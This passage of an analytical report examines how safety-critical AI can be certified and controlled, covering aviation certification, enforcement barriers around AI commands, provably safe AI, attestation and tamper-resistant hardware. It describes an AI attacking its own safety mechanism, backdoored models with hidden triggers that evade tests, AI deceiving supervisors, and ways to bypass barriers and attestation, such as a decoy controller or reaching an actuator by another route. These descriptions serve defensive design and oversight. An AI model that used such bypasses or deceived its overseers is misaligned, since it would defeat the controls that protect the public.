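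Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature. The law kept delegation because the FAA would otherwise need far more engineers than it has. Boeing's quality problems continued after the law passed. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had removed four bolts and not replaced them, and Boeing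 had no record of the work.

### Which steps fail for a trained network

If a neural network controlled the stabiliser, the hazard assessment would be the same, but certifying the software would be difficult. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists most of the difficulties shown in the table below. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that would like to sell such systems.

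| What DO-178C asks for | Conventional code | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Complete requirements | Engineers write them | Much of the intended behaviour exists only in the training data |
| Traceability | Each line leads back to a requirement | No single parameter corresponds to a requirement |
| Derived requirements | The developer lists them | Nobody can read off what else the network learned |
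| Structural coverage | Gaps reveal missing tests or unwanted code | One test can exercise the whole network |
| Robustness | Engineers test limits and invalid inputs | Rare or unfamiliar inputs may produce unexpected outputs |
| Correct code on the aircraft's computer | Engineers test the compiled program | Moving the model from the training computer can alter its outputs |

The coverage problem is the easiest to misread because the network appears to pass. Every input runs through nearly the whole network, so a single image of a runway can produce 100% coverage. In conventional code, a high score is evidence that no unwanted behaviour is hidden in an untested branch. A high score is not evidence of this for a network, because its unwanted behaviour isn't confined to a separate branch that tests could miss.

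How much this matters depends on the assurance level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a machine-learning system can meet the objectives for Level D, which are fewer and don't include structural coverage or tests of every low-level requirement. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempts the same for a system that recognises airport signs at Level C, where both of those objectives apply. It finds no relevant metric for showing that tests cover the network's low-level requirements, and it leaves statement coverage out of its scope as uninformative.

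Stronger methods may fill some of these gaps. Mathematical proofs exist for a few small networks, such as those developed for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, and monitors can track a network's behavior in flight. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Proofs, monitors and protective designs each meet only some of the objectives.

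### EASA's answer: learning assurance

EASA wants developers to show that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, to a level of confidence that suits the risk. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The steps are:

1. **Requirements.** The developer sets requirements for the learned component, defines its operating domain and states what the data must be like, including their origin, accuracy, labelling and completeness.
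2. **Data.** The developer collects, labels and cleans the data, then divides them into three sets: one for training, one for adjusting the model during training (the validation set) and one for the final tests.
3. **Training.** The developer chooses the type of model and the measures of performance, trains the model and records how it was done, so that an auditor can trace each version back to its data.
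4. **Verification of the trained model.** The developer tests the model on data it hasn't seen, checks that small changes to the input don't upset it, and estimates how much worse it could perform in service than in training.
5. **Implementation.** The developer converts the model for the aircraft's computer, shows that the conversion hasn't degraded it and tests it again.
6. **Integration and use.** The component goes back into the conventional process as part of a larger system. Once in service, it records data so that the developer can detect a decline in performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

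Step 4 is where learning assurance has to replace the missing traceability. The developer does this by putting a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same operating domain. A typical bound has the form

P(|E_new − E_training| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap the developer claims and δ is the chance that the claim is wrong. The bound is only as good as the assumption that the data represent real operations, so step 2 has to justify it.

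To check whether the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the range of each operating parameter into bands and counting the examples in every combination. The landing aid has eight such parameters, so ten bands for each would give 100 million combinations. A million images would leave at least 99% of them empty. Developers can exclude the many combinations that can't occur in practice, and they can use wider bands, but someone has to justify both choices. EASA demands evidence of completeness, which *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls a significant engineering hurdle. EASA accepts that no one can codify every background that might appear in an image. In most cases, the assessment still needs extensive expert judgement.

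EASA therefore limits what a learned component may do. For now, it won't accept components trained by supervised learning (on labelled examples) at Level A or B, and it accepts those trained by unsupervised learning (on unlabelled data) only at Level D. It also doesn't let engineers develop a learned component to a lower level because another part would catch its errors, as they can with redundant parts in conventional systems. The limit may affect even the landing aid, which can contribute to a hazardous failure and would therefore normally need Level B. To stay within the limit, its developers would have to show that something outside the network keeps the network's errors from causing anything worse than a major failure.

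EASA's three AI levels measure something else, namely how much authority the system has:

- **Level 1:** the system informs or advises, and the person decides and acts.
- **Level 2:** the system can decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time.
- **Level 3:** the system has full authority, either with a person supervising remotely (3A) or with no one involved (3B).

As the landing aid illustrates, even a Level 1 system can be dangerous, so a developer has to consider both scales.

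### From guidance to binding rules

None of this is law yet. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation (EASA, 2026). The proposal sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and 2 systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the framework would initially limit how critical an AI system can be and would forbid safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Developers could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

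The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects in the same article to any rule that might give AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work. EASA, however, is preparing for AI with more authority. Its proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, from June 2026, adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It is the last concept paper in EASA's current plan, and it too is guidance.

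The FAA, by contrast, has started with individual projects. Under its 2024 roadmap, it uses existing rules wherever they work, begins with low-risk functions and at first approves only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and not "learning" AI, which changes in use. For its first cases, it agrees with each applicant on what evidence is sufficient. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such case from Collins Aerospace, a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function is at Level D, and the FAA accepted a method for showing compliance based on the network's design, training data and test results. The precedent is encouraging, but the case was easy because the pilot can ignore the advice and the engineers presumably had the old algorithm to compare the network with. A network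 that detects runways in camera images has no such reference.

Both regulators are waiting for a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has worked on it since 2019. The first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before the system is used, and only up to Level C. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. A study of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

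The regulators also disagree about what the standard should measure. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants figures for the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The FAA has the better argument. Rigorous process is good evidence for conventional code because engineers have seen how such code performs over many years of flying. They have no comparable record for networks developed under learning assurance, so they can't yet tell how much safety a given amount of rigour provides. Tests of the finished model also depend on representative data, so a standard will probably need both these tests and process requirements.

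### Accident investigation without blame

That record will have to come partly from accidents and near misses, and aviation is unusually good at learning from them. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators read the flight recorders, examine the wreckage and normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days. In the United States, they work for a body that is separate from the FAA and can criticise it. Courts there can't use their conclusions in a claim for damages. Crews can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties.

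These rules don't entirely prevent blame. After the MAX crashes, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government, and American and French investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. But within weeks of the first crash, flight recorder data had pointed to the angle sensor and the movement of the stabiliser. The delay that led to 157 deaths in the second crash came afterwards, when Boeing and the FAA decided how urgently to act.

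A learned component would make part of an accident investigation easier. If the aircraft records the network's inputs, investigators can reproduce the error exactly by running them through an identical copy. Correcting the error is harder, because there is no faulty line of code to rewrite and retraining may create new errors elsewhere. The legal arrangements for investigating incidents are also weaker outside aviation. The EU AI Act doesn't create an independent investigator. A provider reports a serious incident to an authority that can also fine it, so the provider has a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

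### What other sectors could adopt

A water regulator could adopt much of aviation's method without waiting for better AI. It could classify the hazards of a dosing controller before looking at the technology, demand more evidence where the harm would be greater, and exclude learned components from the most dangerous functions for now. It could also require independent checks, fixed versions and a recorder. The 737 MAX case also suggests that if a safety claim assumes an operator will step in within a certain time, someone other than the vendor should test that assumption with ordinary operators.

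Other sectors couldn't adopt the billion-hour figure unchanged, because it came from aviation accident records and a guess at the number of catastrophic failure conditions. A water regulator could do a similar calculation, but it would first need to know how often plants under human control overdose a town's supply.

Other strengths of aviation depend on the structure of the industry. Airbus and Boeing build most of the world's large airliners, and each design stays in production for decades. Regulators can therefore spend years on one design, and a lesson from one accident applies to thousands of nearly identical aircraft. Licensed pilots, approved maintenance and air traffic control also keep those aircraft close to the conditions their designers assumed. But with so few manufacturers, the FAA came to depend on Boeing for knowledge of Boeing's aircraft.

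Waterworks and hospitals buy from many vendors, and each site has its own conditions. Two copies of a dosing controller may start with the same software but adapt to different rivers, meters and operators, so engineers may learn little about one plant from an error at another. Vendors also expect to improve their products far more often than an aircraft maker does. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. The aviation industry can plan around such a date because its aircraft fly for 30 years, but a software vendor is more likely to look for customers whose regulators require less.

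## The case for technical enforcement: checking every command outside the AI

A certificate covers only the version that the vendor tested and the records that the vendor handed over. If an assessor approves a dosing controller in March and the operator widens a limit in August, the certificate stays the same. Certification also works badly when the assessor knows much less about the system than the firm does, as was the case with the FAA and Boeing's MCAS flight-control software.

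Advocates of technical enforcement want protection that doesn't depend on honest records or on understanding the AI. A barrier that compares each dose with a limit gives the same result whether the dose came from a good model, a badly trained one or an intruder. This matters because tests can miss faults. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that someone could plant a backdoor that testers have almost no hope of finding unless they know the input that triggers it. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test that a notified body runs, but the barrier would still cap the dose if the trigger later appeared at the waterworks.

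A barrier is also fast enough to check every command, unlike a human supervisor with a stop button. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governable AI* that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to start a physical action. A processor core can execute hundreds of millions of instructions in that time.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has used this idea for more than fifty years. In 1972, James Anderson wrote a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. He proposed a single checkpoint, the reference monitor, that compares every attempt to read or change a file with a list of who may do what. It has to meet three conditions:

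- It is always invoked, so no program can reach a file by another route.
- It is tamper-proof, so no program can change the checkpoint or its list.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third condition supports the other two because large programs contain undiscovered errors, and an attacker who finds one can use it to bypass the checkpoint or rewrite its list.

A barrier around an AI checks the AI's commands to a pump or steering system, much as a computer checks a program's request to open a file. The barrier is harder to design because blocking a command can be dangerous. Refusing to open a file usually does no harm, but a car that ignores a steering command keeps going straight. The barrier therefore often needs a safe command to send in place of the one it blocks.

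### Governable AI: rules, signatures and a protected platform

Wang and colleagues designed a barrier of this kind and tried to prove that an AI can't defeat it. They assume an opponent far more dangerous than any existing system, one that tries to cause a catastrophe and has every detail of the design. They consider three threats: the AI may issue a dangerous command by mistake (T1), issue one maliciously, for example because an outsider has taken control of it (T2), or attack the safety mechanism itself (T3). They argue that better training and human supervision reduce the first threat but can't rule out any of the three.

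The design has three parts. The first is the rule enforcement module, a program that checks every command and replaces those that break a rule. The second is the set of rules, which the module loads as data. Traffic specialists could write a rule in something close to ordinary language, and a government agency could approve it, without changing the program. The third is an interpreter that translates each rule into a formal language that forbids recursion and probabilities. Each translated rule amounts to a logical expression, a decision tree or a simple state machine, which makes complete checking realistic.

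Officials sign the rules on a computer that is never connected to a network and can stay switched off between signings. The computer calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the rules file, and a chip on the signer's USB key signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the chip. Before loading the rules, the module recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If anyone has altered even one character, the check fails and the module doesn't load the rules. The design can also require several people to sign, such as a majority of a parliament. The developers sign the module itself in the same way, with a different key.

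The third part is the protected platform, which runs the module. At start-up, a security chip checks that the operating system and the module are the signed versions. The operating system lets only the module use the connections to the sensors and actuators (the parts that move something, such as a brake).

In the paper's driving example, a command takes this path. The figures are invented for illustration.

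1. A controller in the car collects readings from the cameras, radar and GPS. The AI runs on a separate computer and has no connection to the steering.
2. The AI asks the controller to turn the wheels 30 degrees while the car is travelling at 100 km/h.
3. The enforcement module applies a signed rule that sets a maximum steering angle for each speed. At 100 km/h, the maximum is 5 degrees.
4. The module changes 30 degrees to 5 and sends the new command to the steering. Under another rule, it might reject the command and ask the AI for a different one.

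The AI could be brilliant or malicious, and the wheels would still turn no more than 5 degrees. That result depends on three assumptions:

| | What Wang and colleagues assume | What the assumption excludes |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices | Products that run both on one computer |
| H2 | The AI attacks only through software and networks | Anyone who can open the box, including the operator |
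| H3 | People can write rules that are adequate for foreseeable risks | Harms that no rule covers |

H2 is reasonable for an AI without hands, but it leaves out an operator who rewires the pump to bypass the module altogether.

### What the proof establishes

The formal proof begins by turning H3 into a premise. It says that a set of rules *q* exists such that, for every command *c* and every state *s* of the vehicle,

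rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*) ∈ AcceptableCommand(*s*)

Here "rectify" is the module's correction of the command. In words, whatever command the AI issues, the corrected command is acceptable in the current situation.

The rest of the proof is about signatures. Two different files can't in practice have the same fingerprint, and only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature. So if the platform's check succeeds, the module in use must be the one its developers signed. The same reasoning applies to the rules. The genuine module therefore applies the genuine rules to every command, so by the premise, every corrected command is acceptable.

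The proof thus shows that the right code is applying the right rules. The safety of those rules comes entirely from H3, and a later section examines whether people can write safe rules. H3 also requires an acceptable command to exist in every state, even if the AI sends nothing. This is demanding, because a car already sliding on ice towards a wall may have no acceptable command.

The proof also assumes, by definition, that the module corrects commands properly, so it can't reveal a programming error in the module. It has no symbol for the steering, and the claim that the steering accepts commands only from the module rests on a separate argument about the operating system. The proof also takes the state *s* from the sensors. If the speed reading sticks at 20 km/h, the module will apply a genuine rule and allow a sharp turn at 100 km/h. On Lion Air Flight 610, MCAS likewise followed its requirements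 while one sensor gave it a false angle-of-attack reading.

Wang and colleagues describe the cryptography as secure even against infinite intelligence, but their calculation covers only an attacker who tries every key. They find that if each of 8 billion people had a 128-core processor, trying every 256-bit key would still take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. An intelligent attacker would look for a faster method. The signature schemes they list, such as RSA, rely on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and a large enough quantum computer could break them. Engineers can switch to newer schemes that resist the known quantum attacks, but the guarantee would still depend on an unproved assumption.

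### What the prototype tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested the enforcement module by having GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, plan routes across grids in which some squares were impassable. They made 10 random maps of each size and ran the test 10 times on each map.

| Map | Success without the module | Success with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
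| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

When the model tried to enter an impassable square, the module reported the error and allowed another attempt. The figures therefore measure how much a planner benefits from having its moves checked and getting extra attempts. The test used a weak planner rather than a hostile one, and one simple rule covered the only hazard. A car in traffic has no complete list of places it must not enter, and it can't always wait for another attempt.

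Wang and colleagues also tested three attacks on the platform. When they altered the module's file, the system did not run it, and when they altered the rules, the system did not open them. They also had another program request access to the actuators, which the operating system denied. These tests show that existing tools can perform the checks, but a determined attacker would try less obvious methods. For example, the code printed in the paper identifies the actuator connection by its file name, so a program with administrator rights on the controller might be able to reach the same connection under another name.

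The prototype also has difficulty meeting Anderson's third condition. The enforcement module may be small, but it relies on Linux to keep other programs away from the actuators, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. Secure boot, which the next section explains, can show that the computer started an unaltered copy of Linux, but not that Linux is free of errors an attacker could exploit afterwards.

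A barrier can be built on a smaller foundation. Engineers have mathematically proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, meets its specification. In a US military research programme called HACMS, professional attackers tried and failed to defeat systems built on seL4 and other verified components, including one in a helicopter that can carry a crew. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* notes that the effort such proofs require has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. That is a reason to keep the verified part of a barrier small rather than abandon verification.

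### Guaranteed Safe AI: from safe commands to safe outcomes

A limit such as a maximum steering angle applies to one command at a time, but some hazards develop over many commands. A dosing controller could keep every dose below the maximum and still let cloudy water through because it responded too slowly to a flood. A barrier can catch this only if it predicts what a series of doses will do to the water.

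Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of designs that make such predictions, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each design has three components, illustrated here with a waterworks:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For a waterworks, it might contain equations for how coagulant acts on river water, with a range of values for how muddy the river can become.
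- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It might say that the chance of cloudy water leaving the plant in the next 24 hours must stay below one in a million.
- A **verifier** checks whether the AI, or the plan it proposes, meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure, which other people can check.

Together these give a quantitative guarantee. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier needs to examine only the proposed doses and their predicted effects.

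Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from Level 0, which provides no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which provides a proof short enough for a person to read. A standard set of tests is at Level 2, and automated searches for inputs that make the system fail are at Levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees start at Level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possibilities it hasn't yet covered. Most of what an assessor can learn from testing a product is near the bottom of this scale.

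People are the hardest part of the world to model. A world model can list everything an operator might do, and the verifier must then check every case. This avoids having to model a human mind accurately, but a long list can make it impossible to find a plan that passes. For example, if the model lets the operator open any valve at any time, the waterworks might have no provably safe plan.

The approach suits some systems much better than others. Engineers already write specifications for keeping a drone or an industrial process within safe limits. But the paper's example of a specification for a diagnostic agent is to diagnose diseases precisely, which only restates the goal and is not something a verifier could check.

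### Provably safe systems

Checking plans against a world model could require a large, complicated verifier, which would again conflict with Anderson's third condition. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose avoiding this by requiring an untrusted AI to supply a mathematical proof with its program or proposed action. A small checker would accept or reject the proof. This leaves the hard part to the AI, because finding a proof can be extremely hard but checking one is easy. Dalrymple and colleagues say that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

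The argument for relying on proofs is that an AI can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, however capable it is, even though a more capable AI may deceive its supervisors or find holes in its software. The method therefore doesn't require the AI to have good intentions. George Necula introduced a version called proof-carrying code in the 1990s, in which a program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to machinery by putting the proof checker in secure hardware. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would make a sequence only after checking a proof that the sequence met a safety specification.

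In their plan, people remain responsible for the specification, and AI helps them find gaps in it. AI also discovers how to do the task, writes the code and finds the proof. The two researchers expect that AI would usually turn what it has learned into ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify easily. If this worked for tasks such as reading a chest scan, it would remove many of the problems that learned components cause for certification. People can't write the code for those tasks themselves, and no one has yet shown that AI can.

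Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They accept that a world without such proofs might be safe, but argue that nobody could be highly confident of it, because a hostile AI would probably find any weakness the designers had missed. This is a good reason to want proofs against a capable attacker, but the argument is weaker for a dosing controller that can't write code, where a simple limit and an independent alarm might be enough.

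The plan also still needs institutions. It requires worldwide standards and laws requiring every maker of powerful hardware to install the checks. Someone would then have to inspect the factories and confirm that each checker is genuine, so certification would still be necessary, but for the checkers rather than the AI.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was supposed to be the largest public test of these ideas. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the paper on Guaranteed Safe AI. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical sectors under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade other countries that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford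 researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine British teams would develop methods for such guarantees.

The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, it cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI to work with its tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to the tools. The programme later made cybersecurity its main focus and dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects could finish.

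Ammann, who has taken over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. The programme is now building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. She says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme is focusing on making society more resilient instead. By early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

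ARIA stopped the larger physical demonstrations before they could succeed or fail, so the change doesn't count against the method. But it leaves the case for using a verified gatekeeper in a power station without the evidence those demonstrations could have provided. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, industrial processes and medical devices, and she lists water and wastewater among the possible uses. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and she leaves open whether it will make another call for applications before then.

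Cybersecurity could still help with physical plants. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids and water systems. Such a firewall has a narrow task and a fairly clear specification, so it is a realistic place to apply Anderson's three conditions.

### What a guarantee claims about the physical world

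A guarantee of this kind is conditional. For the dosing controller, it would say roughly that the chance of cloudy water leaving the plant in the next 24 hours is at most *p*, provided that the river and the plant behave in one of the ways the world model allows, the sensors are as accurate as the model assumes, and the computer is running the verified program. The proof establishes that this limit follows from the conditions, but it can't establish that the conditions hold at the plant.

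*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone can prove a real and highly capable AI safe, partly because the proof could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate enough in the conditions where AI operates, and that a specification can forbid the AI to leave those conditions. Their reply addresses new physics, but everyday facts are a bigger problem. They acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic to people can't be worked out from the laws of physics alone. It depends on facts about human cells, which someone has to measure.

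Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues see it as an advantage that theirs writes them down. A regulator can dispute a stated range for the muddiness of the river more easily than a provider's judgement that its accuracy is "appropriate". The assumptions can also enter the calculation. Suppose that a proof shows the controller never breaks the specification in the model over *n* steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. Then the probability that the real system satisfies the specification is at least

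(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each second, this gives at least 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day and about 55% for a week. The true figures may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But the guarantee weakens quickly with time, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying shorter periods and watching for signs that the model no longer fits, in which case a trustworthy backup should take over. Meeting aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours by this calculation would require an *ε* of about one in 3.6 trillion per second.

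Engineers have to estimate *ε* from records of the river and the plant, because no proof can supply its value. These may be the same records the developers used to train the controller. If the controller and the world model are both based on data from two unusually dry years, the verifier may approve a dosing plan that fails in the first flood.

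## Tamper-resistant hardware and proof of what is running

A certificate or mathematical guarantee applies only to the version of a controller that someone checked, and a regulator can't tell remotely which version a plant is running. Tamper-resistant hardware can produce evidence of which version is running, and an operator would find this evidence very hard to forge.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

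Proof of what a computer is running begins with a private key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a message came from a genuine chip. When the computer starts, a small program in read-only memory runs first and checks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader checks the operating system, which can then check the applications.

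In secure boot, each program checks the developer's signature on the next one and runs it only if the signature is valid. The protected platform in *Governable AI* starts this way. Secure boot prevents unapproved software from running, but it doesn't show an outsider what the computer is running.

Attestation provides that information. Before starting the next program, each program calculates its hash, and the hardware adds the hash to a running value:

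m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(next program))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If anyone alters a program or the starting order, the final value changes. The chip signs this value with its private key, and the signed report is the attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier compares it with the expected values, and the relying party decides whether to trust the attester.

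A trusted execution environment (TEE) gives some protection if an attacker breaks into the operating system after start-up. It is an isolated area of a processor that keeps its code and data out of reach of the rest of the computer, including the operating system and its administrator. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint data, and cloud companies rent them to customers.

### Checking the approved version at a waterworks

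Suppose the dosing controller runs in a TEE. The regulator could check it like this:

1. At approval, the regulator records the hashes of the model, the program that runs it and the file of dose limits.
2. Every hour, the regulator's server sends the plant a new random number.
3. The TEE measures what it has loaded, and the chip signs the measurements together with the random number.
4. The server checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the hashes match the approved ones, and that the random number is the one it has just sent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same three checks for AI that helps to assess grant applications. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report.
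5. If a check fails, the regulator contacts the plant.

The hashes must cover the limits as well as the model. If the regulator leaves out the limits file, the operator can later widen a limit and every report will still pass. A controller that keeps learning at the plant causes a different problem, because each update changes its hash.

The plant can also set the pump to accept commands only from a controller with a recent valid result from the check. Birkholz and colleagues list hazardous chemical processing among the uses for this arrangement. The plant would then need staff who can dose by hand, or a failed network connection could leave the town with untreated water.

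The vendor can keep the model secret, because a hash doesn't reveal the file it was computed from. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to audits. A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs the auditor's tests on the model and signs a report that links the model's hash to its score. Users can later confirm that their answers came from the model that received that score. The operator of a self-driving car could use the same method after a crash to prove which model was controlling the car.

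Their prototype was slow and expensive. Running an 8-billion-parameter language model in the TEE cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without a TEE and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in TEEs to reduce the overhead to about five times. A dosing model is usually far smaller than a language model, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle there.

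The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. Schnabl and colleagues propose letting a provider audit a compressed copy and use the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from the full model. That record doesn't establish that the two behave alike, so a regulator of safety-critical systems should insist on testing the version that the plant will run.

*Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required them to run AI models in trusted execution environments (TEEs). It also finds that Google rents out TEEs but doesn't offer them through the service that runs its Gemini models. A plant that sends its readings to such a service can't yet get evidence of what is running there.

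### What a valid report does not prove

A valid attestation report proves that the approved software started and that nobody had altered it, but not that the software is safe. A controller trained only on data from two dry years would still pass every hourly attestation check.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used a TEE to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a particular safety filter. The check detected every change they made to the filter's code, the signed report or the answer. But one of the filters they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. A user could therefore receive valid proof that the filter had run alongside an answer it should have blocked. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

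Attestation also can't establish what the computer is connected to. An operator could use an approved controller to answer the regulator's requests while a different one runs the pump. Requiring the controller to sign each command would help, but only if the operator can't replace the electronics that check the signature. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers a similar question for military drones and describes ensuring that nobody swaps out the protected chip as a very difficult problem. It is easier at a waterworks, which stays in one place, so an inspector can seal the cabinet and trace the cables.

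### What happens when someone opens the case

People with physical access have defeated protected processors, so designers also have to decide what the hardware should do when somebody interferes with it.

| Design | Response to interference | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Leaves a trace that an inspector can find | Someone has to inspect it |
| Tamper-resistant | Makes interference slow and difficult | A determined attacker may have enough time |
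| Tamper-responding | Erases its keys or disables itself | A false alarm can stop a working system |

Many devices combine these designs. The right choice depends on whether it is enough to discover tampering later. If a vendor secretly changes a chest-scan tool, a broken seal may be enough evidence to end its contract. Bypassing the limit on a disinfectant pump may cause harm before the next inspection, which is a reason to use hardware that responds immediately. But a controller that erases its keys during a flood creates another hazard unless the plant can fall back to a safe state.

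Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware. The approach is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors rely on seals and cameras to detect diversion of nuclear material. Tamper evidence is a sensible standard for a country with thousands of AI chips, because the country would have to interfere with many of them to gain much. It is less suited to a waterworks, where the operator would need to tamper with only one device.

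### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

ARIA, the British research agency behind Safeguarded AI, commissioned the most detailed design for building such protection into AI chips, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). Petrie and colleagues, including ARIA's Dalrymple and Ammann, developed it mainly for agreements between countries that don't trust each other, so it targets accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models in data centres.

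A **secure enclosure** surrounds the accelerator and its memory. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. The owner or a treaty could also require the device to disable the accelerator permanently. A **guarantee processor** inside the enclosure checks how the accelerator is used. Its design would be public so that rival countries could look for backdoors. The processor could require a software update at set intervals, such as every three months, and block the accelerator if no update arrived.

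An **interlock** is the strongest way to connect the two chips. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would have to pass through the guarantee processor, which satisfies Anderson's condition that no request can take another route. A processor that only monitored the accelerator would depend on measurements that an owner might falsify. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest building the interlock into the network interface controller, which links the accelerator to others. An outside company might be able to do this without the chip manufacturer's help.

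The processor could stop a chip from working outside an approved location or without a current licence, limit the computing power used to train one model, or let a model run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. It could also halt a large training run until the model had taken a required test. These rules control who may train or run a model and under what conditions, so they would not detect a bad dose.

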